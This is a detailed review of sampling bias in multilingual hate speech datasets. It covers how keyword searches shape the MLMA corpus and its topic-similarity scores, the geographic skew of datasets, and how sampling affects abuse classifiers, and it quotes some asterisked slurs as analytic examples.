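| Gender | 638 (11%) | 27 (0.7%) | 548 (16%) |
| Sexual orientation | 514 (9%) | 12 (0.3%) | 0 |
| Religion | 68 (1%) | 146 (4%) | 145 (4%) |
| Disability | 1,089 (19%) | 177 (4%) | 1 (0.03%) |
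| Other | 890 (16%) | 1,386 (35%) | 1,782 (53%) |

Each column adds up to the total number of tweets in that language, so even harmless tweets have a "target". A French tweet that cheers for *les rebeus* is labelled "normal" for hostility but still counts under origin. The table therefore shows what annotators thought each tweet was about, whether or not the tweet attacked it.

Such gaps could come from the search words, real differences between the communities, the wording of the labels, or how annotators used them. The evidence suggests that each gap has a different mix of these causes.

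The Arabic corpus has only one case that targets disability, most likely because of the search words. When Ousidhoum and colleagues sorted the MLMA keywords by target in 2020, they found no Arabic keywords aimed at people with disabilities, so the search could find such insults only by accident. The team attributes the English figure to the fact that English speakers commonly insult each other with demeaning terms for disabled people, and those terms fill the English corpus. This doesn't explain the Arabic figure, because Arabic has similar insults, such as *mutakhallif* ("backward" or "ret\*rded") and *muʿāq* ("disabled").

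For French, part of the gap comes from annotation. M\*ngol is a common French insult that comes from an outdated word for people with Down's syndrome, but it is also the name of a people. Annotators chose origin as the target attribute for several tweets that use the word as an insult, and for at least two of these they chose "Indian/Hindu" as the target group. The English labels don't fully match either, since 1,571 tweets have people with special needs as their target group but 1,089 have disability as their target attribute.

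The team attributes the absence of Arabic tweets labelled as sexual orientation to the wording of the labels. The Arabic terms for gender, gender identity and sexual orientation are almost the same, so annotators may have chosen another label. The released tweets give this some support, since annotators labelled at least one Arabic tweet containing *shawādhdh* ("deviants"), a widespread insult for gay people, as origin. The zero is therefore at least partly a result of the labels. This doesn't explain why French has only 12 cases, since the French terms are distinct.

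The 2019 paper attributes the many Arabic tweets against women to demeaning terms that are common in the language. In her thesis, Ousidhoum repeats this explanation and adds "the choice of search keywords". *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate speech datasets in African languages, suggests that this second cause is important. It has only 2 cases of gender-based hate in Algerian Arabic, against 269 about ethnicity, and 6 in Moroccan Arabic, against 150. Those datasets cover other countries and use other labels, so the comparison is loose, but a gap that large is hard to explain by how often Arabic speakers insult women.

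Neither the paper nor the thesis explains why French has only 27 gender tweets. The French words that recur in the corpus concern origin, disability and politics, and hardly any are sexist insults, so the search probably missed most sexist French tweets. Others may be counted under a different attribute, because each tweet gets only one target attribute. For example, a French tweet that calls a woman a *connasse* (roughly "b\*tch") and tells her to take her Arab songs and go home is counted only under origin.

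The English figure has the opposite problem. C\*nt and tw\*t refer to women's genitals, but in Britain people use both mainly against men. Annotators labeled a tweet saying "he's a f\*cking tw\*t" with the attribute gender and the target group women. The number of such tweets among the 638 is unknown, but a search for these two words will bring in many.

The paper links French hostility towards people of African descent to debates about immigration, a topic the team had searched for. Many English tweets in the origin category repeat "sh\*thole countries", a phrase that news media attributed to Donald Trump in January 2018. Some users wrote it to mock him, and annotators still marked several of their tweets as offensive. The large Arabic "other" category includes a good deal of political abuse, such as tweets that call supporters of Egypt's president Sisi pigs. Much of this abuse wouldn't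 qualify as hate speech under a definition that requires an attack on people for their ethnicity, religion or gender.

Cultural differences entered the corpus through the search words, because the team kept phrases that speakers of each language used and dropped those they didn't. The corpus therefore can't be used to measure those differences. Finding out whether Arabic speakers insult women more often than French speakers do would require tweets in both languages that weren't selected using a list of insults.

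### The classifiers

The team trained classifiers for all five questions, using 80% of the tweets for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. It compared a baseline that always gave the most common label, logistic regression on word counts, and small neural networks called bidirectional LSTMs, which read a text word by word in both directions. Large pretrained models have since replaced these networks, so the scores are of historical interest. The team trained some networks on one question in one language, and others on several questions or all three languages at once. For the multilingual networks, it used word embeddings, numerical representations that place words with similar meanings close together even across languages.

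The table gives micro-F1, which pools all decisions regardless of label, averaged over the three languages.

| Question | Most common label | Logistic regression | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directness | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Hostility type | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Target attribute | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Target group | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Annotator's sentiment | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

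The neural networks did best on directness, the only question with two possible answers, though labeling every tweet "indirect" would score 0.79 in English. On hostility type, the question closest to ordinary hate speech detection, the best network barely beat logistic regression. Macro-F1, which gives rare labels the same weight as common ones, is much lower on every question except directness. For target group, logistic regression averaged 0.30 and the best network 0.20.

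Training on all three languages together usually made the results worse, which the team suggests may be due to the different label distributions. The exception was target group, where adding the other languages raised macro-F1 from 0.04 to 0.11 in English, from 0.21 to 0.37 in French and from 0.04 to 0.13 in Arabic. This is probably because each of the 16 groups had few examples in any one language and the names of groups translate fairly well.

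If the team is right about label distributions, the keyword search harmed multilingual training by helping to create the differences between the languages. The experiment can't test this, because all the training and test tweets came from the same searches and the team never trained a classifier on tweets collected another way. Comparing the languages doesn't help either, since the search words, the annotators and the number of tweets also differ between them.

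The test sets are also too small for the rare labels. A tenth of the French tweets is about 400, and around three of those would concern gender. Only one Arabic tweet concerns disability, so a classifier cannot be both trained and tested on that label. A low score may result from such gaps in the sample, but it may equally come from labels on which annotators agreed only slightly more than chance.

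## Measuring the trace of search words in finished corpora

If a keyword search shapes what a corpus is about, the search words should resemble the words that dominate the finished corpus. In their 2020 comparison, Ousidhoum and colleagues based two scores on this idea, B1 and B2, which require a list of search words but no hate speech labels. They applied the scores to eleven corpora in seven languages: the three parts of the MLMA corpus, two other English corpora (one by Waseem and Hovy, the other by Founta and colleagues), two other Arabic corpora, and one corpus each in German, Italian, Portuguese and Indonesian.

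The corpora differ greatly in size. Ousidhoum lists 469 tweets for the German one and 25,188 for the one by Founta and colleagues. The Founta corpus originally had 80,000 tweets, but the team had to download them again and could get only those that nobody had deleted. The Waseem and Hovy corpus shrank from 16,914 tweets to 3,810, presumably for the same reason. The scores therefore describe what was left of these corpora by 2020, and hateful tweets had probably disappeared more often than harmless ones.

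### Topic models and word embeddings

A topic model identifies groups of words that tend to occur in the same posts. The team used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which treats each post as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. The researcher chooses the number of topics, and the program estimates the probabilities that best explain which words occur together. The topics have no names, so people interpret them by reading their most probable words.

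One topic from the French part of the MLMA corpus begins with m\*ngol, *gauchiste* ("leftist") and *sale* ("filthy"), all of which were on the team's French search list. A search can also leave a trace in words that aren't on the list. A topic from the Waseem and Hovy corpus includes "andre", the name of someone who appeared on *My Kitchen Rules*, whose hashtag was a search term.

To compare words that are related but not identical, the team again used word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, or list of numbers. Cosine similarity compares two vectors by the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. "Immigrant" should score higher with "refugee" than with "kitchen".

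### How B1 and B2 work

Let T be the set of topics, n the number of words taken from each topic, and m the number of search words. For a topic word w and a search word k, sim(w, k) is their cosine similarity. B1 is the mean similarity within each topic, averaged over the topics:

B1 = (1/|T|) Σ_t [ (1/nm) Σ_w Σ_k sim(w, k) ]

B2 takes only the highest similarity in each topic and averages those:

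B2 = (1/|T|) Σ_t max sim(w, k)

Suppose a corpus has two topics of two words each, and the search words were "immigrant" and "invasion". The similarities below are invented.

| Topic | Topic word | "immigrant" | "invasion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | immigrant | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | border | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | kitchen | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | judge | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The four similarities in topic 1 average 0.6 and those in topic 2 average 0.1, so B1 is (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35. The highest similarities in the two topics are 1.0 and 0.2, respectively, so B2 is (1.0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.60.

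In a corpus of realistic size, a single match hardly affects B1. With 8 topics, 8 words per topic and 10 search words, B1 is the average of 640 similarities. If one similarity rises from 0.2 to 1.0, an exact match, B1 rises by 0.8/640, or about 0.001. Even if all eight topics gain such a match, B1 rises by only 0.01.

B2 has the opposite weakness, because one exact match gives a topic the highest possible score, whatever its other words are. Taking more words from the same topics, or adding search words, can raise B2 but never lower it. This tends to give the Indonesian corpus, with its 126 search words, a higher score than the Italian one, with 5.

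B1 also doesn't reflect how LDA groups the words. If all topics have the same number of words, swapping words between them doesn't change the average. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) makes a similar point about mean average cosine distance (MAC), a score researchers use to look for social stereotypes in embeddings. MAC is also an average of averages, and the grouping of the words has no real effect on it.

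The formula for B1 simplifies further. If every vector is scaled to length 1, cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors, and

B1 = w̄ · k̄

where w̄ is the average vector of all the topic words and k̄ that of all the search words. Two lists with no words in common will therefore give almost the same B1 if their average vectors are close.

### Scores for the eleven corpora

The team varied the number of topics from 2 to 100 while taking eight words from each, and then varied the number of words while keeping eight topics. Ousidhoum explains that they chose eight topics because the topics were stable between 8 and 12.

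B1 changed little in most corpora, but in French it was 0.34 with 2 topics, 0.21 with 7 and 0.37 with 100. The lowest of these scores came from a topic count right next to the team's standard setting. With 100 topics, the French corpus has only about 40 short tweets per topic, so the topics are probably unreliable. LDA also involves chance, and the team doesn't report repeated runs at the same setting, which would show how much of the variation is random.

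In the German data, B1 was highest, at 0.41, with two words per topic and lowest with 100. This makes sense because the tweets were found with ten search terms about refugees. A topic's top words are likely to be search terms or closely related words, and a longer list adds ordinary vocabulary.

Ousidhoum and colleagues found weak correlations between the scores and basic properties of the corpora, such as the number of tweets or search words. The strongest was −0.36, and they concluded that the scores don't depend on these properties. But with only eleven corpora, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the data can't rule out a moderate dependence.

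The most relevant result for keyword-based sampling comes from a corpus of Levantine Arabic. According to the team, its creators collected tweets from the accounts of Syrian and Lebanese political figures, and it was less tied to the search words than the other corpora, though it may instead reproduce the style of those accounts. The paper gives no separate figure for this difference. In a further experiment with other embeddings, the Levantine corpus scored only 0.01 to 0.03 lower than the Arabic part of MLMA.

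It is also unclear whether the Levantine corpus is a real exception. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a sample found with hate-related keywords. Its top words include the name of the Lebanese politician Gebran Bassil, which fits the first account better, though a keyword search could also have brought in his name. The team scored the corpus with a general Arabic list, and a corpus about Lebanese politics could score low on that list however its creators had found the tweets.

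### Similar corpora or an insensitive score

For two corpora, Ousidhoum and colleagues replaced the general search list with one specific to the corpus. The list for the Waseem and Hovy corpus included "mkr", "victim card" and "race card", and the list for the sectarian Arabic corpus named religious groups, such as Shia, Sunni and Christianity. Most scores stayed the same or moved by 0.01, and the largest change was 0.03. They call this "a symptom of high similarity" among the English and Arabic corpora.

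That conclusion doesn't follow from the test, which changed the list but not the corpus. A small change in the score shows that two lists are about equally close to the topics of one corpus. There are at least two other explanations for the small change. The lists may have overlapped, since the general list covered several corpora and seems to have included some of the specific words. The score may also be too insensitive to distinguish the lists, as the arithmetic of B1 suggests. Changing the number of topics moved the French score by 0.16, more than five times the largest effect of changing the list.

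The team ran a further experiment that can test the second explanation. They trained new embeddings on hate speech corpora, one set for English and one for Arabic, and sorted the MLMA search words by target. They then computed B1 for each group of words.

| Corpus | Origin words | Religion words | Gender words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: MLMA | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| English: Founta and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
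| English: Waseem and Hovy | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Arabic: MLMA | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Arabic: sectarian | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Arabic: Levantine | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Since the words came from the MLMA list, a score that tracks search words should be highest for MLMA. MLMA scores highest in only one of the six comparisons, English gender words. In Arabic, the sectarian corpus scores higher than MLMA on all three groups of words.

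The sectarian corpus scores lower for religion words than for gender words, although its creators searched for the names of religious groups. The other two Arabic corpora show the same order, with gender highest and origin lowest. The simplest explanation is that the order comes from the embeddings or the word groups, which all three corpora share. The team instead suggests that the sectarian corpus contains overlooked targets, and Garg and colleagues take its scores as a sign that it also covers origin and gender. Both could be right, but these scores are poor evidence for either claim.

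One experiment supports the score. The team replaced the embeddings with WordNet, a database that arranges English word senses in a hierarchy, and measured similarity by how close two words are in it. They excluded tweets labelled normal or non-hateful. This time MLMA scored highest on all three groups, with 0.33 for origin, 0.28 for religion and 0.35 for gender, while the other two English corpora scored 0.26 or 0.27 on each. However, many words weren't in WordNet and received a similarity of zero, so MLMA may have scored higher partly because fewer of its words were missing.

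The topics are also evidence against high similarity between the corpora. The top words of hateful tweets are mostly slurs in the English part of MLMA, but include "mkr", "sexist" and "kat" in the Waseem and Hovy corpus. In Arabic, Ousidhoum found sect names in one corpus, politicians in another and mainly insults in MLMA. Some slurs recur across the English corpora, but the lists still differ in ways that B1 averages out. The score's insensitivity therefore explains the 0.03 better than similarity between the corpora does.

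*The SAME score* (2022) presents cases where three scores based on cosine similarity, including MAC, fail to detect biases. B1 is not one of the three, but it is built in nearly the same way as MAC, so these cases are a general reason for caution.

Researchers disagree on what a steady B1 score means. The team treats it as a strength of the Levantine corpus. Garg and colleagues read a steady score in the Waseem and Hovy corpus as a sign of topic bias, because it means that each additional topic is as close to the search words as the earlier ones. They also credit the 2020 paper with showing that biased sampling harms performance on other datasets, but that paper trained no classifiers.

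### The missing baseline

A B1 of 0.37 doesn't show how strong the trace of the search words is, because nobody knows what tweets collected without a search would score. Ousidhoum and colleagues didn't score a random sample in any language. A score of 0.37 would indicate a strong trace if random French tweets scored 0.10 on the same list, but almost none if they scored 0.35.

Even a random sample of all tweets would be an incomplete baseline. Hateful tweets contain slurs however researchers find them, so a hate speech corpus should resemble a list of slurs more than ordinary tweets do. To isolate the effect of the search, researchers would need hateful tweets from a random sample, which take a lot of work to find. It would be easier to mix tweets from a keyword search with random ones in known proportions and check whether B1 rises with the share from the search.

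Comparing languages also requires a baseline. English scores in the table run from 0.79 to 0.96 and Arabic ones from 0.64 to 0.75, but this does not show that English corpora are more biased, because the two sets of scores come from separately trained embeddings. In one set of embeddings, most words may be close together whatever they mean, which would raise every score. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) reports that flaws in a widely used cosine-based test make its results incomparable between embeddings, and *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) makes comparability a formal requirement for such scores.

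The choice of embeddings affects B1 more than the choice of corpus does. The highest B1 the team reports with the pretrained embeddings used for the main results is 0.41, while every score with the new embeddings is at least 0.64. The team attributes the increase to the different size of the embedding spaces. The new embeddings were also trained on the same tweets they were used to score, where search words and topic words often occur together.

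The pretrained embeddings were multilingual. Orthogonal transformations aligned the languages by rotating or reflecting a whole set of vectors so that translations end up near each other. These transformations leave all angles within a language unchanged. Since B1 compares French topic words with French search words, the alignment changes neither a French score nor any tendency of French vectors to lie closer together than Arabic ones.

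The scores may be more useful for checking a corpus after each round of searching, a use the team suggests. The language, embeddings and settings then stay the same, so a change in the score has fewer possible causes. Reading the top words of each topic would take a few minutes and probably reveal more than the scores.

Topic models can also compare posts within a single corpus, which gives a kind of baseline. In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) estimated which tweets in the corpus by Founta and colleagues were in African American English and combined these estimates with the abuse labels. Most topics had no association with the dialect, but Garg and colleagues report that one topic full of words common in the dialect was more likely to be marked as abusive. The method can show which topics stand out in a corpus,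 but the corpus still lacks the tweets that the search missed.

### Where the people who wrote the posts live

The way researchers find posts can make a corpus over-represent some countries as well as some words. Tonneau and colleagues measured this geographic bias. They reviewed 143 hate speech datasets in eight languages and kept the 75 that were documented, available and focused on hate speech. Of these, 29 were in English, 12 in Arabic and 6 in French. The English datasets held 623,272 labelled posts, the Arabic 478,326 and the French 25,486.

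The team inferred authors' countries for English, Arabic and Spanish, using only Twitter data. They obtained tweet IDs from nine English, six Arabic and four Spanish corpora and requested the tweets' location data from Twitter. If a tweet had a geotag, they assigned its country to the author. Otherwise they ran the location in the user's profile through Google's geocoding service. They checked 50 of these matches per language by hand, and 92% to 96% were correct.

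Coverage was a bigger problem than accuracy. Tonneau and colleagues found a country for 52% of all labelled Arabic posts but only 8% of the English ones. They had to exclude deleted tweets and users without a usable location, and they warn that people in some countries may be more willing to share where they are. They couldn't trace the MLMA corpus, so the countries of the people who wrote its posts remain unknown.

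Most of the English-speaking authors whose locations were identified were in the United States and the United Kingdom. India, Nigeria and Pakistan were under-represented relative to both their numbers of English speakers and their Facebook and Instagram audiences. Jordan dominated the Arabic data, while Egypt, Algeria and Iraq were under-represented.

The survey gives no such figures for French. *French Hate Speech Superset* (manueltonneau, 2024) combines 18,071 posts from five corpora but, unlike the *arabic hate speech superset*, has no column for the author's country. Ousidhoum suspects that the French part of MLMA leans towards Europe, because its hateful tweets are mainly about immigrants and refugees even though many people in North and sub-Saharan Africa use French. This is inferred from the tweets' topics, and French speakers in Africa can also write about immigration.

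A newer corpus suggests that the gap matters. *Camer-Hate-FR* (Onana, 2026) presents 46,825 messages from Cameroonian Facebook pages, YouTube channels and WhatsApp groups, more than all six French corpora in the survey combined. Its description states that models trained mainly on European French perform poorly on these messages, but gives no scores.

### What geography reveals about search words

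Search words can affect which country a corpus's text comes from. One Spanish corpus in the survey used Chilean expressions as search words, which helps explain why Chile is so prominent in the Spanish data. But the survey didn't vary the search words while holding everything else constant, so it can't show how much of the overall skew they cause.

Jordan's lead in Arabic has another explanation. *Arabic Hate Speech Dataset 2023*, released by Elnagi, Abu Al-Haija and colleagues (2024), contains roughly 403,700 tweets, which make up 84% of the Arabic posts in the survey. Its search used keywords but was also restricted to users in Jordan's main cities, so any list of Arabic words would have produced Jordanian tweets. Leaving this corpus out of the count would show whether the other five have a skew of their own.

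Much of the geographic imbalance in English corpora comes from Twitter itself. Tonneau and colleagues compared the corpora with every tweet posted during 24 hours in September 2022. Countries' shares of the corpora and of Twitter correlated at 0.99 for English, 0.43 for Spanish and 0.21 for Arabic. The team also found large gaps between the corpora and Twitter in English, so the high correlation doesn't rule out geographic bias from English keyword searches.

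The two findings are compatible because one dominant country can produce a high correlation. In an invented example, the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria write 50%, 12%, 10% and 8% of English tweets but 70%, 12%, 3% and 2% of the tweets in a corpus. The correlation between the two sets of shares is above 0.99, although Nigeria's share of the corpus is only a quarter of its share of English tweets.

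Location also affects what a search word means. Tonneau and colleagues note that P\*ki is a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan but a racial slur in Britain, so the same query can return insults from one country and ordinary conversation from the other. Annotators need to know which country a post came from. In the survey, 63% of the Arabic corpora document where both their posts and their annotators came from, and the two locations at least partly match. None of the English corpora documents both. Almost half of the crowdworkers who labelled the English tweets in Founta and colleagues' corpus were in Venezuela.

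To measure the effect of the search words alone, researchers would have to run two word lists on the same platform over the same period without a location filter, then compare the countries of the people whose posts each list returned. They would also need the countries of the people in a random sample of posts from that period, since even a neutral list would reproduce the platform's imbalance between countries.

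## Experiments on how sampling changes classifiers

To find out whether a sampling method leads a classifier to make more mistakes, researchers have to train classifiers on corpora collected in different ways and test them on posts from outside those corpora. Topic models and similarity scores only describe the corpus. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) was among the first studies to run such tests.

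### One classifier on six corpora

Wiegand and colleagues compared six English corpora. Three were boosted random samples: the tweets from Founta and colleagues, a small mixed corpus by Razavi and colleagues, and 312,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, used in a contest on the data science site Kaggle. For the other three, researchers largely chose the topics. Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter for their 17 terms, Kumar and colleagues picked Facebook pages on subjects that attract abuse, and Warner and Hirschberg drew on several sources.

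The team merged each corpus's labels into two, abusive and not abusive. They trained FastText, a simple, fast text classifier, on nine tenths of a corpus and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every post had been in the test set. They report macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. To estimate how much of the abuse was explicit, they counted the abusive posts that contained at least one word from a lexicon of abusive words.

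| Corpus | Sampling | Abusive posts | Explicit share of the abuse | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | Boosted random | 9.6% | 76.9% | 88.2 |
| Founta and colleagues | Boosted random | 14.1% | 75.9% | 87.3 |
| Razavi and colleagues | Boosted random | 31.9% | 64.7% | 83.3 |
| Warner and Hirschberg | By topic | 14.3% | 51.3% | 71.8 |
| Waseem and Hovy | By topic | 35.3% | 44.4% | 80.5 |
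| Kumar and colleagues | By topic | 58.1% | 32.7% | 70.4 |

Topic queries produced a smaller share of explicit abuse (44%, in the Waseem and Hovy corpus) than boosted random sampling (76%, in the Founta corpus), although both corpora consist of tweets. So keyword search doesn't always fill a corpus with slurs, but it did in the 2017 corpus by Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, whose search terms came from Hatebase. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, matched that corpus against lists of slurs and swearwords and found a listed word in 99% of the tweets.

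Implicit abuse is usually harder for classifiers to detect, so scores should fall as the share of explicit abuse falls. The scores follow this pattern with one exception. Less of the abuse is explicit in the Waseem and Hovy corpus than in the Warner and Hirschberg corpus, but the classifier scored almost nine points higher on the Waseem and Hovy corpus.

### Football as a sign of sexism

To explain the exception, Wiegand and colleagues listed the words most strongly associated with abuse in each corpus. In the Founta corpus, these were insults and swearwords. In the Waseem and Hovy corpus, they included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport", because many of its sexist tweets are about whether women should commentate on football. In the Warner and Hirschberg corpus, "Hollywood" and "CBS" were among the best predictors, which reflects the antisemitic claim that Jews control the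 American media.

The team then collected 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport and ran them through the classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy corpus. It flagged 70% as abusive, but the researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% were. At most 25 of the roughly 350 flagged tweets were therefore abusive, so the classifier's precision was no higher than about 7%. The team chose these tweets to expose a known weakness, so this figure doesn't measure the classifier's precision on Twitter as a whole.

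They also removed words from the Waseem and Hovy corpus and retrained the classifier. Macro-F1 fell from 80.5 to 76.3 without the 17 search terms. It fell to 74.7 without 25 words, such as "announcer", that were strongly associated with abuse in the corpus but unrelated to it in meaning. The search terms helped the classifier recognize both abusive and harmless tweets, since #WomenAgainstFeminism appeared mostly in abusive tweets and "gamergate" mostly in harmless ones.

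These drops are harder to interpret than the football result. Removing informative words from any corpus is likely to lower the score somewhat, and the team doesn't report the same experiment on a less biased corpus. But they chose the 25 words from only the top 100, so other misleading words probably remained.

One account wrote 99% of the racist tweets in the corpus, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. With a random split, tweets by the same person end up in both the training and the test data, so the classifier can score well by recognising that person's style or favourite subjects. It's impossible to tell from the score how much of its success comes from the topic and how much from the author.

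Testing on other corpora removes this advantage. A classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy corpus scored 61.7 at best on the other five, compared with 80.5 on its own. Classifiers transferred well between the Wikipedia and Founta corpora, scoring 85.8 and 84.7. Wiegand and colleagues conclude that corpora with biased sampling and much implicit abuse transfer badly, but the corpus by Kumar and colleagues only partly fits this pattern. A classifier trained on it scored 69.3 on the Wikipedia comments, about one point less than on its own corpus, perhaps because the explicit abuse on Wikipedia is easier to detect.

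### Two ways of sampling the same source

The six corpora also differ in platform, size and labelling rules, any of which could explain the differences in scores. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, therefore applied both kinds of sampling to the same source. They did this separately for the Wikipedia comments and for about 1.8 million posts from the platform Civil Comments.

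They drew random samples of 20,000 posts from each source, and samples of the same size from posts that contained words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". For Civil Comments they added a sample of posts that mentioned "Trump". They drew each kind of sample three times and trained support vector machines, an older type of classifier, on words and short phrases. The table gives scores for the abusive class only. The explicit share is based on the first sample of each kind and a hand-checked list of 151 abusive words.

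| Sample | Abusive posts | Precision | Recall | F1 | Explicit share of the abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, random | 9.5% | 85.2 | 53.3 | 65.6 | 64% |
| Wikipedia, topic words | 6.2% | 76.9 | 39.2 | 52.0 | 65% |
| Civil Comments, random | 8.1% | 66.4 | 22.6 | 33.7 | 32% |
| Civil Comments, topic words | 9.3% | 69.1 | 18.2 | 28.9 | 39% |
| Civil Comments, "Trump" | 13.6% | 70.4 | 26.9 | 38.9 | 39% |

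Sampling by topic words lowered F1 by 14 points on Wikipedia and by 5 on Civil Comments. Both drops are larger than the 2 to 3 point differences between repeated random samples from one source. But with random sampling, moving from Wikipedia to Civil Comments lowered F1 by 32 points, so Razo and Kübler conclude that the source can matter more than the sampling. The effect of the source includes the effect of the labels, since the two corpora define abuse differently.

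They also put the effect of sampling at about 1%, which is too low. Macro-F1, the measure used in the 2019 study, falls by 6.6 points on Wikipedia and 2.7 on Civil Comments when calculated from their scores for each class.

The comparison also shows that sampling by topic words doesn't necessarily reduce the share of explicit abuse, which hardly changed on Wikipedia and rose on Civil Comments. Part of the contradiction with the 2019 figures may come from the word lists. When Razo and Kübler applied the large lexicon behind those figures to their random Wikipedia sample, it matched 77% of the harmless comments, so the shares of 44% and 76% are doubtful as absolute figures. The ranking of the corpora may still be right, since Wiegand and colleagues used one lexicon for all of them and checked a sample by hand.

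The "Trump" sample supports the explanation for the high score on the Waseem and Hovy corpus. Its F1 score was 10 points higher than that for the wider set of topics, and also higher than that for the random sample. Abuse about one person may be more repetitive and so easier to predict, though the larger number of abusive training posts probably helped too.

Razo and Kübler tested each classifier only on the kind of sample it was trained on, so a low score for a topic sample may mean that the classifier is worse or that its test posts are harder. Training on one kind of sample and testing on the other would distinguish between these explanations, but they left that for later work.

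### The harmless posts matter too

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained BERT, an early pretrained language model, on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tested it on tweets from the Founta corpus and the Waseem and Hovy corpus. It detected 94% of the abusive tweets and 62% of the hateful tweets in the Founta corpus, but only 35% of the racist tweets and 26% of the sexist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy corpus. It correctly classified 96% of the normal tweets.

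They then varied the composition and size of the training data. With more harmless comments for each toxic one, the classifier wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more toxic ones. Macro-F1 barely changed, at 89.6 with equal numbers of both and 89.9 with roughly ten harmless comments per toxic one. Enlarging a balanced training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments left accuracy unchanged, which fits the theory that more data of the same kind doesn't correct a skewed selection.

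A topic model assigned 54% of the comments to topics specific to Wikipedia, such as citing sources and deleting articles. Removing the harmless comments on these topics raised accuracy on every group of test tweets.

| Test tweets | All training comments | Without harmless comments about Wikipedia | Without any comments about Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta corpus) | 94% | 96% | 95% |
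| Hateful (Founta corpus) | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Sexist (Waseem and Hovy corpus) | 26% | 30% | 28% |
| Racist (Waseem and Hovy corpus) | 35% | 40% | 32% |
| Normal (Founta corpus) | 96% | 97% | 97% |

The gains are small, but a different class ratio can't explain them, because changing the ratio always reduced one type of error but increased the other. Accuracy on Wikipedia didn't fall. Removing all comments on these topics, including toxic ones, gave smaller gains and lowered accuracy on racist tweets, but a team can do it before paying for labels.

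The corpus consists of random comments and extra ones by users whom Wikipedia had blocked, so a keyword search didn't cause this skew. A classifier trained only on the Wikipedia topics still made a mistake much like the one about football. It flagged many normal tweets, apparently because they didn't resemble the harmless comments it had learned from. A keyword search can cause the same problem, because the harmless posts it finds also contain the search words.

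### Abuse without slurs and slurs without abuse

Yin and Zubiaga studied two mistakes that classifiers make: missing abuse that contains no slur or swearword, and flagging harmless posts that contain one. They used a list of 1,532 slurs from Hatebase and 298 other swearwords, and three corpora with separate labels for abuse, offensive language and normal posts. In the 2017 Davidson corpus and the Founta corpus, they counted posts labelled hateful as abuse. The third corpus, AbuseEval, contains tweets that its creators relabelled. The original search for them used milder terms, such as "you are" and "gun control".

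| Corpus | All posts with a listed word | Abusive posts without one | Normal posts with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson corpus (2017) | 99% | 22 of 1,430 (2%) | 3,992 of 4,163 (96%) |
| Founta corpus | 32% | 2,292 of 4,965 (46%) | 5,517 of 67,881 (8%) |
| AbuseEval | 15% | 2,163 of 2,927 (74%) | 583 of 9,460 (6%) |

Sampling with a slur list can exclude most implicit hate before annotators see it. The Davidson corpus has 22 hateful tweets without a listed word, so a test set made from a fifth of the corpus would contain about four of them. Slur lists also match offensive tweets more often than hateful ones. In the Founta corpus, 87% of offensive tweets contain a listed word, compared with 54% of hateful tweets.

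However, a classifier trained on a corpus full of slurs doesn't necessarily learn to rely on them. In the Davidson corpus, normal tweets contain listed words almost as often as hateful ones, so the presence of such a word is a weak predictor of the label. The association is much stronger in the Founta corpus. Cramér's V for listed words and labels, calculated from Yin and Zubiaga's test statistics, is 0.16 in the Davidson corpus, 0.36 in AbuseEval and 0.76 in the Founta corpus, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

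Yin and Zubiaga trained and tested BERT on each of three corpora. It wrongly flagged normal posts containing listed words most often on the Founta corpus, and much less often on the Davidson corpus than on the other two. Probability theory predicts this pattern when one corpus contains only search results and another adds them to random posts.

The annotators probably contributed to the difference. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues told theirs not to judge a tweet by its words alone, while Founta and colleagues gave brief definitions. Yin and Zubiaga point to a tweet in the Founta corpus that uses a reclaimed form of the n-word and is labelled hateful. Tweets in the Davidson corpus that use the word similarly are labelled "offensive". Comparing two finished corpora can't separate the effect of such instructions from the effect of the search.

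In all three corpora, BERT was much more likely to miss abuse without listed words than to flag normal posts that contained them. When it recognised abuse with a listed word as harmful, it often labelled the post merely offensive.

Macro-F1 over the three labels fell when Yin and Zubiaga tested the classifiers on other corpora. The classifier trained on the Davidson corpus scored 75.2 on its own corpus, 63.3 on the Founta corpus and 47.7 on AbuseEval. The classifier trained on the Founta corpus scored 73.8 on its own corpus, 58.2 on the Davidson corpus and 54.4 on AbuseEval.

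Surprisingly, the Davidson classifier did better on implicit posts from the Founta corpus than the Founta classifier did on implicit posts from the Davidson corpus. Yin and Zubiaga attribute this to the weaker link between words and labels in the Davidson corpus. But the Davidson classifier also tended to label normal posts without listed words as offensive, even in its own corpus, so it may have caught more implicit abuse only because it flagged more posts. The two test sets also differ in difficulty.

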